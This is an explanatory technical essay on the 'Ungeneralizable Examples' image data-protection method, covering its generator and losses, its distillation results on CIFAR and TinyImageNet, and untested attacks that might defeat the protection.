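In *Ungeneralizable Examples*, the protector can only change the images. The partner trains the authorised network on the published images in the ordinary way, so the protector cannot retrain that network to spoil its outputs. Ye and Wang's design goal is that the partner should need no extra loss, new component or additional computation compared with training on unaltered images. The alteration should also be hard to see, keep hackers' networks from learning, and withstand attacks, including from architectures that the protector did not anticipate.

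### What each side has

The protector has full access to the images it wants to protect, but it may own only part of the data that others train on, and it cannot interfere with anyone's training. It can alter the images only once, and it leaves their labels unchanged. The altered images then replace the originals for both sides.

Any network with a different architecture or different starting weights counts as a hacker's network. If the authorised network is a ResNet-18, another ResNet-18 that starts from different random weights should fail to learn from the images.

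The hacker has the authorised network's architecture and parameters because Ye and Wang do not require the protector to keep them confidential. This is a demanding assumption, and *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later presented a design that keeps the authorised model's weights undisclosed. The assumption fits some of the uses that Ye and Wang suggest better than others. In federated learning, several organisations train one network together without pooling their raw data, and a central server sends the initial network to all of them, so an outsider could plausibly get a copy. An outsider could also plausibly get one when researchers publish their data together with their code. Ye and Wang also suggest altering data for one recipient in case somebody intercepts it on the way, but the interceptor would not necessarily have that recipient's network.

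The hacker's attack is to train a network $f'$, with weights $\theta_A$, to match the outputs of the authorised network $f_\theta$ on the altered images $x_u$:

$$\min_{\theta_A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_u}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_u)\,\|\,f'_{\theta_A}(x_u)\big)$$

The transfer set consists of the images on which the partner trained the authorised network, so their noise does not confuse the teacher.

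### From the objective to a generator

Ye and Wang start from an objective with two parts. Let $\ell_{hack}(x)$ be the loss of the hacker's network on an image $x$ with its correct label, and $\ell_{auth}(x)$ the loss of the authorised network. For each image, they look for noise $\delta$ within a bound $\rho$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\ell_{hack}(x+\delta)\;+\;\big|\,\ell_{auth}(x+\delta)-\ell_{auth}(x)\,\big|$$

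The first part of the sum is the objective used for error-minimising noise, with the hacker's network as the stand-in. The second part keeps the authorised network's loss the same on the altered image as on the original. The researchers do not optimise this sum directly, because they consider the usual alternation between training a stand-in network and adjusting the noise inefficient, and because equal losses would not guarantee that the authorised network learns the same things from both images. They replace both parts with other losses, and the replacement for the first part works quite differently from error-minimising noise.

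They also do not adjust the noise on each image separately. They train one network, the generator $\mathcal{G}$, which takes in an original image and puts out an altered one. According to Ye and Wang's supplement, it shrinks the image to a quarter of its height and width, passes it through six residual blocks like those in a ResNet, and enlarges it again. A clamp then limits the change to each colour value:

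$$x_u=\min\big(x+\rho,\ \max(\mathcal{G}(x),\,x-\rho)\big)$$

The bound $\rho$ is 0.04 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. If a colour value is 0.50 and the generator proposes 0.58, the published image gets 0.54. The bound equals about 10 of the 255 steps on an 8-bit colour scale, slightly more than the usual 8 for unlearnable examples. The noise differs from image to image and shows some of the original's details. Once the protector has trained the generator, altering another image takes a single pass through it.

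The generator's total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{all}=\mathcal{L}_{gm}+\lambda_{fd}\,\mathcal{L}_{fd}+\lambda_{ud}\,\mathcal{L}_{ud}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{gm}$ is the gradient matching loss, $\mathcal{L}_{fd}$ the feature distance loss and $\mathcal{L}_{ud}$ the undistillation loss. The two $\lambda$s are weights.

### Gradient matching keeps the data learnable for the partner

The protector first trains its own copy of the authorised network on the original images, from the agreed starting weights $\theta_0$. This gives a sequence of weights $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots$, one for each pass through the data. The protector keeps the weights from a random sample $\tau$ of these passes. At each of them, it compares the gradient that the network gets from an original image with the gradient from the altered version. If $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of the network's loss on image $x$ at the weights $\theta_t$,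 the gradient matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gm}=\frac{1}{|\tau|\,n}\sum_{t\in\tau}\ \sum_{x}\mathrm{Dist}\big[g_t(x),\ g_t(x_u)\big]$$

Dist is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. For the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, it is 0.04.

Training updates a network's weights in steps, using gradients. If two copies start from the same weights and get the same gradient at every step, they end up with the same weights.

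The idea comes from Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*. They wanted to replace a large training set with a few synthetic images that would train a network nearly as well. Their first formulation compared only the final weights of two networks, one trained on the real images and the other on the synthetic ones. They thought the final weights could be too far from the starting point, with many local minima on the way, and that the network might not reach them in a practical number of steps. So they made the synthetic images produce gradients similar to those of the real images throughout training. A small network trained on 50 synthetic images per class, 1% of the number in the CIFAR-10 training set, reached 53.9% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the same number of randomly chosen real images and 84.8% for the whole training set.

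Ye and Wang's task is easier in some respects. They keep the same number of images, change each one by at most 0.04, and need the images to work for only one set of starting weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues wanted theirs to work for many.

The match is still only approximate. Cosine distance ignores the length of a gradient, so an altered image could give the right direction but a much smaller step. The protector also compares gradients only at weights the network reached while training on the original images. When a partner trains it on the altered images, its weights will drift from that path, and the usual small random batches add further differences.

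This loss does not protect the data on its own, because the unaltered images already match their own gradients perfectly and a generator trained only on $\mathcal{L}_{gm}$ could return them unchanged. However, the loss applies to just one network at a few sets of weights, so the generator can still alter the images in ways that disturb other networks.

### Feature distance makes the data misleading for everyone else

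The protector does not know which networks hackers will use, so Ye and Wang choose the noise with CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and an image's features resemble those of a text that describes it. They expect noise that misleads such a general encoder to mislead many other networks too.

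Let $F$ be CLIP's features for the original image and $F'$ those for the altered one, both scaled to length 1. The first part of the loss moves them apart:

$$\ell_{feat}=-\|F-F'\|^2$$

The second part, called a triplet loss, uses the text encoder. For every class, the protector encodes the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Let $F_y$ be the features of the text for the correct class, and $F_{far}$ those of the text that is *least* similar to the original image. For a photograph of a cat, this could be "A photo of a truck". Then

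$$\ell_{tri}=\|F'-F_{far}\|^2+\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|F'-F_y\|^2\big)$$

The first term pulls the altered image's features towards the truck text. The second pushes them away from the cat text, but only while their squared distance from it is less than the margin $\alpha$. The feature distance loss $\mathcal{L}_{fd}$ is the average of $\ell_{feat}+\ell_{tri}$ over all images.

For features of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If the original photograph has a similarity of 0.15 with the truck text, then without noise $\ell_{feat}$ is 0 and $\ell_{tri}$ is 1.70. If the noise lowers the altered image's similarity with the original to 0.6 and raises its similarity with the truck text to 0.25, $\ell_{feat}$ becomes −0.80 and $\ell_{tri}$ becomes 1.50, so their sum falls from 1.70 to 0.70. The push away from the cat text contributes nothing here because, with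 Ye and Wang's margin of 0.1, it has an effect only if the altered image has a similarity above 0.95 with its own class's text. Image and text features in CLIP are rarely that similar, so the pull towards the wrong class and the push away from the original probably account for nearly all of the losses' effect on the noise.

This loss first appeared in an attack on trained networks. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of generator, clamp and bound of 0.04 to make classifiers give wrong answers. With only the two parts that *Ungeneralizable Examples* kept, the noise cut CLIP's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 88.5% to 10.6%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 94.6% to 53.1%, so it also worked on a different network, but much less well. The full attack, which brought the ResNet-50 down to 41.8%, had two additions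 that Ye and Wang left out. It used a classification loss, and it repeatedly reworded the text prompts to undo the attack before training the generator again.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) found that noise designed to fool a trained classifier can also ruin the training of a new one. A new network trained on images with this noise and their original labels could not learn to classify natural images. When the researchers instead gave each image the label of the wrong class that its noise imitated, the images became useful for training. They concluded that such images have useful content under the "wrong" label. If the same holds for UGEs, a hacker's network trained on the cat photograph learns to associate some features of trucks with the label "cat". This would differ from the shortcut created by error-minimising noise, which need not resemble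 any real class.

It also suggests an attack that Ye and Wang do not test. A hacker could replace the published images' labels with CLIP's predictions and train on the result. Whether this would work depends on how much the noise contains features that other networks recognise, and the ResNet-50 figures suggest that it does only partly.

### The undistillation loss changes the images

The first two losses do nothing specifically to stop a hacker from copying the authorised network. For that, Ye and Wang adapt the nasty teacher loss. Let $p$ be the authorised network's probabilities for an altered image, and $q$ those of a stand-in for the hacker's network. The loss is the average over all images of

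$$-\log p_y\;-\;\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

The two terms have the same roles as in the nasty teacher loss, but Ye and Wang use them to change the images rather than the teacher's weights. They freeze both networks and pass the gradient back through them to the generator. The authorised network's outputs on the published images should then be of little use to a student.

The partner can therefore train normally without knowing about the loss. The protection also covers only the published images, because it does not change the authorised network's outputs for any other picture.

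The altered images do not exist yet when the protector trains the generator, so its copy of the authorised network must have learned from the originals. The hacker, however, copies the partner's network, which learned from the altered images. The undistillation loss can affect the partner's network only to the extent that the two networks behave alike, and the gradient matching loss should make them alike.

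The first term of the undistillation loss makes the image easier for the authorised network to classify correctly. This is the same step used to produce error-minimising noise, with the authorised network as the frozen stand-in.

### Training the generator

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The protector trains the authorised network on the original images and saves its weights at several points. It also sets up a hacker network with random weights, which it never trains.
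2. It gives the generator its initial weights and computes CLIP's text features for all the classes.
3. It passes original images through the generator and clamps the results to within 0.04 of the originals.
4. It picks one of the saved sets of weights at random and computes the gradient matching loss there.
5. It puts the original and altered images through CLIP and computes the feature distance loss.
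6. It puts the altered images through the authorised network and the random hacker network, and computes the undistillation loss.
7. It updates the generator to lower the weighted sum of the three losses, and returns to step 3 until the training converges.
8. It passes every image through the finished generator and publishes the results.

The supplement gives these settings:

| Dataset | $\lambda_{fd}$ | $\lambda_{ud}$ | $\omega$ | $\alpha$ | Temperature | Passes through the data |
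|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |

The KL term's weight in the total loss is $\lambda_{ud}\,\omega$, which is 0.01 for all three datasets. The nasty teacher loss also multiplies this term by $T^2$, but Ye and Wang do not show that factor in their formula. If their code includes it, the weight is 0.16 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for the other two datasets.

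A protector can also authorise several networks by averaging the gradient matching and undistillation losses over all of them and leaving the feature distance loss unchanged. The altered images then have to match more training paths at once, and Ye and Wang warn that the results may get worse as the number of networks grows.

### Why a random stand-in should lead to confident outputs

A random network seems at first an odd stand-in for the hacker's network, which will not stay random. Ye and Wang say that any arbitrarily initialised network will do and that the protection extends to other networks, but they do not explain how the loss makes the outputs less useful. The following derivation is not theirs, and it assumes that the untrained stand-in gives roughly the same probability to each of the $K$ classes.

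Under this assumption $q_i$ is $1/K$ for every class, and the KL divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_i p_i\log(K p_i)=\log K-H(p)$$

where $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ is the entropy of the teacher's softened outputs. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. The number of classes is fixed, so the only way to increase the divergence is to lower the entropy. Apart from a constant, the loss for one image is then

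$$-\log p_y+\omega\,H(p^{(T)})$$

Both terms approach their minimum when the authorised network puts all its probability on the correct class. The protector therefore looks for noise that makes the authorised network extremely confident in the correct class, even at a high temperature.

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) use the same quantity for the opposite purpose, to prevent overconfidence. They penalise low entropy while training a network's weights, and note that this penalty corresponds to the KL divergence from the network's outputs to the uniform distribution. The undistillation loss contains that divergence with a minus sign, so it favours confidence.

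Pereyra and colleagues also give the gradient of the entropy $H$ with respect to a raw score, which is $p_i(-\log p_i-H)$ at temperature 1. A gradient step that lowers the entropy raises the scores of classes whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. For the chest X-ray with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.435. Only pneumonia is above the threshold, so its score rises and the scores for tuberculosis and a broken rib fall.

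When the teacher is fully confident, every term of the student's KL loss vanishes except $-\log q_y$, where $q$ now stands for the student's own probabilities. This remaining term is the cross-entropy loss for the label, computed at the student's temperature. The hacker who copies the authorised network would in effect be training on the labels again, which the feature distance loss already makes unproductive. If the derivation is right, the undistillation loss should reduce a distilled student's accuracy to about that of a label-trained student, but not much lower.

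A nasty teacher can do more harm than that because Ma and colleagues' loss instead compares it with a network that has already learned the task. The teacher can therefore also increase the divergence by giving high scores to classes to which the trained network assigns low probabilities. The next table shows the effect in the X-ray example at temperature 4, with scores for pneumonia, tuberculosis and a broken rib.

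| Teacher's raw scores | Softened probabilities | KL from the trained network | KL from a uniform stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 0 (normal) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 8, −8, 6 (false peak) | 0.62, 0.01, 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 24, 4, 0 (confident) | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.04 |

The false peak diverges more from the trained network's output than the confident output does. When a uniform output stands in for the trained network's, the confident output diverges far more, and the cross-entropy term also favours it.

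With a uniform stand-in, the KL divergence also cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 for CIFAR-100. At a weight of 0.01, the KL term could change the total loss by at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CIFAR-100. Most of the effect would then have to come from the cross-entropy term, which also makes the teacher more confident in the label. If the code includes the factor of $T^2$, the limits rise to about 0.4 and 18, and the KL term could dominate on CIFAR-100.

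The assumption of near-equal probabilities does not always hold. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. With one choice of activation function and pooling layer, the networks usually guessed each class about half the time, but with another, most of them assigned nearly every image to a single class. Greater depth made such a bias stronger, and image preprocessing also affected it. These guesses don't show how unequal the probabilities were, since a network can favour one class while giving it only slightly more probability than the others. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth measured the probabilities in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, and their untrained ResNet-50 gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an average probability close to 1.

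The temperature reduces this problem, as Francazi and colleagues also note. Suppose the stand-in's raw score for one of ten classes is 10 higher than for the others. At temperature 1, that class gets a probability of more than 0.999. At temperature 4, the setting for CIFAR-10, it gets 0.58 and each of the others gets 0.05. At temperature 20, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.09, which is fairly close to uniform. The derivation is therefore safer for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

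If the stand-in does favour one class, the KL divergence has a second component:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-H(p)+\sum_i p_i\log\frac{1}{q_i}$$

The sum grows when the teacher gives probability to classes to which the stand-in gives little. In the example at temperature 4, a fully confident teacher gets a divergence of 0.55 for the favoured class and 3.05 for any other. Confidence in the correct label is still the best solution for images of the other nine classes, but for images of the favoured class the KL term now works against the cross-entropy term and could produce false peaks like those of a nasty teacher. A protector could avoid this by briefly training the stand-in first. In Pellegrino and colleagues' experiments, the average probabilities moved to around 0.1 for every class during the first pass through the data.

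## How much distillation recovered, and how much the loss took back

In Ye and Wang's main experiment, the authorised network is a ResNet-18. The hacker trains other networks on the altered images, either to predict the labels or to copy the authorised network's outputs on the same images. The experiment compares complete UGEs with images made without the undistillation loss.

The partner's network learned well from both versions. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.34% accuracy without the loss and 93.89% with it, against 95.05% when it trained on the original images. The corresponding figures were 75.26%, 74.68% and 78.24% on CIFAR-100, and 60.88%, 59.54% and 63.08% on TinyImageNet.

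For the hacker, the useful number is the share of the lost accuracy that copying brings back:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{distilled}}-A_{\text{labels}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{labels}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{distilled}}$ and $A_{\text{labels}}$ are the accuracies of the distilled and the label-trained student on clean test images, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training on the original images. The share is zero if the teacher adds no accuracy, and negative if the hacker would have done better with the labels. Ye and Wang do not calculate the share, but it can be calculated from their accuracies, which the table gives in per cent.

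| Dataset | Hacker's network | Clean images | Without the loss: labels | Distilled | Share recovered | With the loss: labels | Distilled | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network (CNN) | 86.57 | 46.97 | 75.23 | 71 | 26.46 | 32.08 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 56.97 | 69.08 | 34 | 30.63 | 37.22 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 75.07 | 77.45 | 13 | 36.08 | 47.59 | 20 |
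| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.05 | 45.95 | 87.10 | 84 | 26.12 | 35.23 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.92 | 22.05 | 63.52 | 88 | 32.11 | 26.94 | −14 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.26 | 21.59 | 58.23 | 74 | 28.33 | 25.34 | −7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.24 | 16.46 | 40.45 | 39 | 16.55 | 15.50 | −2 |
| TinyImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 56.00 | 14.62 | 36.39 | 53 | 15.79 | 19.69 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet | ShuffleNetV2 | 59.90 | 13.97 | 49.82 | 78 | 22.75 | 21.06 | −5 |
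| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 63.08 | 15.34 | 42.93 | 58 | 17.55 | 24.42 | 15 |

### Without the undistillation loss

The alteration lowered the accuracy of the hacker's plain network on CIFAR-10 by 39.60 points, and distillation recovered 28.26 of them, or 71%. A ResNet-18 with different starting weights from the authorised model recovered 84% of its lost accuracy and ended up 8 points below its accuracy on clean images. MobileNetV2 rose from 22.05% to 63.52% on CIFAR-100, recovering 88%. Distillation recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in seven of the ten cases.

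ResNetC-32 had already reached 75.07% from the labels alone, so there was little left to recover, and its recovery of only 13% doesn't show that the protection held. The 75.07% is odd, since the closely related ResNetC-20 reached 56.97%. Ye and Wang give a single accuracy for each setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether such differences are typical or accidental. It is also unclear why a ResNet-18 student was the most accurate copy on CIFAR-10 and the least accurate on CIFAR-100.

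The TinyImageNet figures contain an error. Ye and Wang print each accuracy next to its change from the clean baseline, and for the distilled students the two mostly disagree. MobileNetV2's 36.39% is 19.61 points below its baseline, but the printed change is −6.18, which would match an accuracy of 49.82%, the figure printed for ShuffleNetV2. ShuffleNetV2's printed change of −16.97 would match 42.93%, the figure printed for ResNet-18. Some of the numbers are probably one column off. If the printed changes are right and the accuracies wrong, MobileNetV2 recovered 85% instead of 53%, and ShuffleNetV2 63% instead of 78%, so both still recovered more than half.

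### With the undistillation loss

The loss lowered the distilled student's accuracy in all ten cases, by 17 to 52 points. Accuracy fell from 75.23% to 32.08% for the plain network, and from 87.10% to 35.23% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The partner's accuracy fell by at most 1.34 points.

On CIFAR-10, the loss lowered the accuracy of both distilled and label-trained students, the latter by 20 to 39 points, so much of its effect has nothing to do with copying. The likely reason is the cross-entropy term in the loss, which pushes the noise in the same direction as error-minimising noise and so may add a shortcut.

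On the other two datasets, the loss made label training more successful. MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 22.05% to 32.11%, and ShuffleNetV2's on TinyImageNet from 13.97% to 22.75%. The other four networks improved too, one of them by only 0.09 points. The generator can change each colour value by only 0.04, so the three losses trade off against each other. If the code multiplies the KL term by the square of the temperature, the term has 25 times as much weight on these datasets as on CIFAR-10, which could leave less room for the noise that defeats label training.

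A hacker will use whichever method works better. With the loss in place, copying the teacher still beats training on the labels by 6 to 12 points on CIFAR-10, but training on the labels now works better on CIFAR-100. If the hacker uses the better method each time, the loss cuts MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.52% to 32.11%, a large drop but smaller than the distilled figures alone suggest. The students also stay well above random guessing, with ResNetC-32 at 47.59% on CIFAR-10. Ye and Wang do not test a student that learns from both the labels and the teacher.

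Complete UGEs also protect somewhat less well than images that nobody is supposed to learn from. Ye and Wang compare their method with five kinds of unlearnable examples using images made with the feature distance loss alone. Networks trained on these images reached 22.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.35% on CIFAR-100, which is within the range of the other methods, but the authorised network also fails on them. With complete UGEs, the hacker's ResNet-18 reached 26.12% on CIFAR-10 and 16.55% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is higher than for any of the five other methods, which range from 1.60% to 13.75%. This comparison is rough because the set-ups differ slightly.

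### Each loss on its own

For CIFAR-10, Ye and Wang also trained the generator on one loss at a time. With only the feature distance loss, the authorised network itself reached just 22.59% accuracy. A plain network distilled from it reached 17.39%, about the same as the 18.36% it reached when trained on the labels. The distillation attack works only if the authorised network has learned something useful.

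With only the undistillation loss, the authorised network reached 94.52% accuracy. A plain network distilled from it reached 73.38%, but the same plain network reached 85.87% when trained on the labels, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on clean images. A hacker with these images would have no reason to distil from the authorised network. The undistillation loss is therefore useful only alongside another loss that makes the labels useless for training, and that second loss on its own leaves the data open to distillation.

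The same result shows that the loss does more than make the authorised network very confident in the correct class. If that were its only effect, copying would amount to training on the labels, and the two students should be about equally accurate. Instead the copy was 12.49 points less accurate. The gaps for ResNetC-20, ResNetC-32 and ResNet-18 were 7.26, 6.22 and 4.00 points. The copying procedure did not cause these gaps, because a plain network that copied a normal teacher on the original images reached 88.06% accuracy.

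False peaks could account for the rest. An untrained stand-in network may favour one class, and at CIFAR-10's temperature of 4 this could produce high scores for wrong classes. The smallest student was also harmed most here, as small students of nasty teachers often were. Ye and Wang do not show the authorised network's outputs on altered images, which would reveal whether false peaks occurred. On CIFAR-100, where the higher temperature makes confidence a safer explanation, students that copied on complete UGEs scored 1 to 5 points below label-trained ones. That gap is closer to what confidence alone would produce, but there is no CIFAR-100 test of the undistillation loss on its own.

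### More than one partner

A hospital may want to share its scans with several partners, each with its own network. Ye and Wang's supplement has results for this case, all on CIFAR-10. Where there are several teachers, the last column gives the result for the student distilled from the teacher most useful to the hacker.

| Authorised networks | Their accuracy | Hacker's network | Clean images | Labels | Distilled |
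|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 93.89 | Plain network | 86.57 | 26.46 | 32.08 |
| Two ResNet-18s | 93.27, 93.83 | Plain network | 86.57 | 43.28 | 53.60 |
| Three ResNet-18s | 90.39, 89.64, 90.24 | Plain network | 86.57 | 72.42 | 75.32 |
| Plain network and ResNet-18 | 82.95, 93.08 | Plain network | 86.57 | 45.26 | 48.92 |
| Plain network and ResNet-18 | 82.95, 93.08 | ResNet-18 | 95.06 | 50.43 | 55.06 |
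| ResNet-18, federated | 93.44 | Plain network | 85.62 | 49.08 | 54.46 |
| ResNet-18, federated | 93.44 | ResNet-18 | 95.04 | 69.60 | 72.11 |

With three authorised networks, most of the protection is gone even without distillation. The hacker's label-trained network loses 14 points to the alteration, and each partner's network loses about 5. Distillation adds only 1 to 3 points to the hacker's result, depending on the teacher.

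The three authorised networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Noise that barely changes the gradients of all three probably has as little effect on networks with many other starting weights, including the hacker's. If so, the problem is the gradient matching loss, and a better undistillation loss would not help. Ye and Wang likewise blame the strict matching of training paths for the weaker results with mixed architectures, and they name the growing number of authorised networks as a limitation of their method. A protector could publish a different altered version for each partner, but nobody seems to have tested what a hacker could do with several versions of the same image.

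The federated test is also less reassuring than the main experiment, although federated learning is the first use Ye and Wang suggest for UGEs. They split CIFAR-10 between two servers with five classes each. Each server altered its own images for a shared ResNet-18 without seeing the other's data, and the shared network was trained on both sets. It reached 93.44%, compared with 95.05% for ordinary joint training. The hacker's ResNet-18 reached 69.60% from the labels and 72.11% by copying, compared with 26.12% and 35.23% for the same kind of network in the main experiment.

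The supplement presents this as a success because copies remain 20 to 30 points below normal training. It doesn't explain why the protection is much weaker than with a single owner, or say which class names each server used. If each used only its own five, its noise would never pull an image towards the other server's classes, which could leave part of the task learnable.

### A transfer set without the noise

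Ye and Wang say their method is robust to several types of attack, but they test only distillation on the altered images, using the KL term alone, and ordinary training with various architectures. The hacker they describe has the authorised network's weights and could do much more.

The simplest change would be to copy the partner's network using clean pictures of the same kind. The undistillation loss does not cover these, and the network should behave like an ordinary classifier on them, since its test accuracy is almost normal. Ye and Wang do not test clean pictures, unrelated pictures or images generated by data-free distillation. A clean transfer set would probably restore most of a student's accuracy, and testing this would take little compute.

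A hacker with no other pictures could still change how the student copies the teacher. If the loss mainly makes the outputs confident, a higher temperature undoes some of that confidence. In the X-ray example, the confident scores of 24, 4 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00 at temperature 4, but they give 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10 at temperature 12. Higher temperatures and a separate small classifier for the teacher's outputs were among the methods that worked against nasty teachers in 2021 and 2022, but Ye and Wang tried neither.

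### Reusing the authorised weights

A hacker who trains the authorised architecture from its starting weights gets the same network the partner gets, which is 93.89% accurate on CIFAR-10. The protection therefore matters only against hackers who lack those weights or need a different network.

Ye and Wang test the hacker's networks only from fresh random starting weights. They do not report what happens if a hacker adds a little noise to the published starting weights or builds a larger network around them, so it is unknown how close another network's start must be to the authorised one for it to learn from the altered images.

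The trained weights may be even more useful, and an experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests how. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and moved its first two blocks of layers into a new network with random weights elsewhere. They then froze those blocks and trained the rest on unlearnable images. For comparison, they did the same with the last two blocks. The network given the early blocks did better on clean test images than the one given the later blocks. Early layers that have learned the noise pass on misleading values, which good later layers cannot correct.

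In Ye and Wang's setting, the hacker already has good early layers because the authorised network has learned the content of the images. The hacker could freeze those layers, add new later layers of any design and train the new ones on the published images. The new network would still partly depend on the authorised one, but it could be smaller or do a different task.

Results from other pretrained networks support the same conclusion. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained all their layers further on protected images. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the noise made almost no difference (55.53% against 55.73%). Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. Evidently, a network that already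 recognises objects can connect their features with the labels, so it relies less on the noise.

The authorised network should be a better starting point than an ImageNet network because it has already learned the classes in question. But UGE noise may also resist this attack better than error-minimising noise. Li and colleagues' defence, which ties the noise to wrong classes, held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The feature distance loss also pulls images towards a wrong class, though by a different method. Li and colleagues' comparison covers six earlier kinds of unlearnable data but not UGEs.

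### Removing the noise or training around it

Ye and Wang report no attempt to remove the noise. A hacker could convert the published images to greyscale or compress them, then use the cleaned images to train on the labels or to copy the authorised network. Greyscale and compression each recovered most of the accuracy lost to error-minimising noise, but less of the accuracy lost to some other kinds of noise, so their effect on UGEs is hard to predict.

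Dang and colleagues' progressive staged training leaves the noise in place and changes the training instead. It needs neither clean images nor an authorised network. It looks for the moment when the noise starts to crowd out the real image content that a network learns at first, then slows the training of the early layers.

To detect it, they look at the values just before the last layer for a sample of the altered images. Noise is an easy pattern, so once a network relies on it, images of the same class form tight clusters that lie far apart. A score measures the distance between classes relative to the spread within them. When the score passes a threshold, the method returns to the weights from before the last pass and multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$ by

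$$\alpha_i=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,i/(\beta\tau)-l}}$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ counts how often the score has passed the threshold, and $\beta$ sets how many layers each such event affects. With 20 layers and $\beta=1/5$, the first event almost stops learning in layers 1 to 3, halves the rate in layer 4 and leaves the later layers nearly unaffected. A second event moves the boundary to about layer 8. For CIFAR-10, Dang and colleagues set $\beta$ to one half, so the first event stops roughly half of the network, and their algorithm then goes no further.

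The full version also randomly varies the colours of the training images, turns some images grey, and ends with a round of training that updates all layers again. The next table gives the average accuracy of six architectures on CIFAR-10 in Dang and colleagues' experiments.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Staged training only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.20 | 78.55 | 93.25 |
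| Error-minimising noise | 21.50 | 63.43 | 88.53 |
| Error-minimising noise hardened against adversarial training | 27.51 | 61.74 | 78.39 |
| Synthetic noise from random points | 16.50 | 44.23 | 82.57 |
| Adversarial noise | 12.53 | 65.56 | 68.55 |

The colour changes and the final round contribute a lot, since staged training alone averages 25 points below the full version against error-minimising noise. The full version takes about five times as long as ordinary training, which would do little to deter a hacker working with small images.

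The last row is the most relevant to UGEs. It uses noise that Fowl and colleagues designed to fool a trained classifier. That noise is similar to the noise from the feature distance loss. For ResNet-18, the full version raised accuracy on such images from 6.82% to 85.08%, although some other architectures gained much less. UGE noise comes from a generator and has to satisfy two other losses, so these figures may not apply to it. But they show that low accuracy after ordinary training is weak evidence of protection. Dang and colleagues also tried to make noise with their own training method in mind, and it protected the images poorly.

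In all of these tests, every training image carries noise. In Ye and Wang's setting, the protector may own only part of the data, but they report no experiment that mixes UGEs with clean images. Dang and colleagues tested error-minimising noise with one image in five left clean, and a ResNet-18 reached 83.90% accuracy with ordinary training and 92.86% with the full version of their method.

### Recovery attacks and certified learnability

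Fine-tuning on clean images repaired networks trained on error-minimising noise. Wang and colleagues call this a recovery attack, and it keeps the weights within a set distance of where they started. With a fifth of the clean training set, a ResNet-18 recovered to 78.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.01% on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues had developed their own noise to resist this. While making it, they repeatedly added random changes to the stand-in network's weights, so that the noise also had to work for many similar networks. This helped only a little, as the attack still raised accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37% on CIFAR-10 and reached 32.19% on CIFAR-100.

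Wang and colleagues also wanted to give protectors a guarantee. Test results only describe the networks that somebody has tried, so they calculate an upper limit on the clean accuracy of a whole family of networks, which they call certified learnability. The protector trains a surrogate network on the protected data, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its weights 1,000 times, and measures the accuracy of each resulting network on clean images. The limit for a fraction $q$ of networks comes from the accuracy at a higher quantile,

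$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

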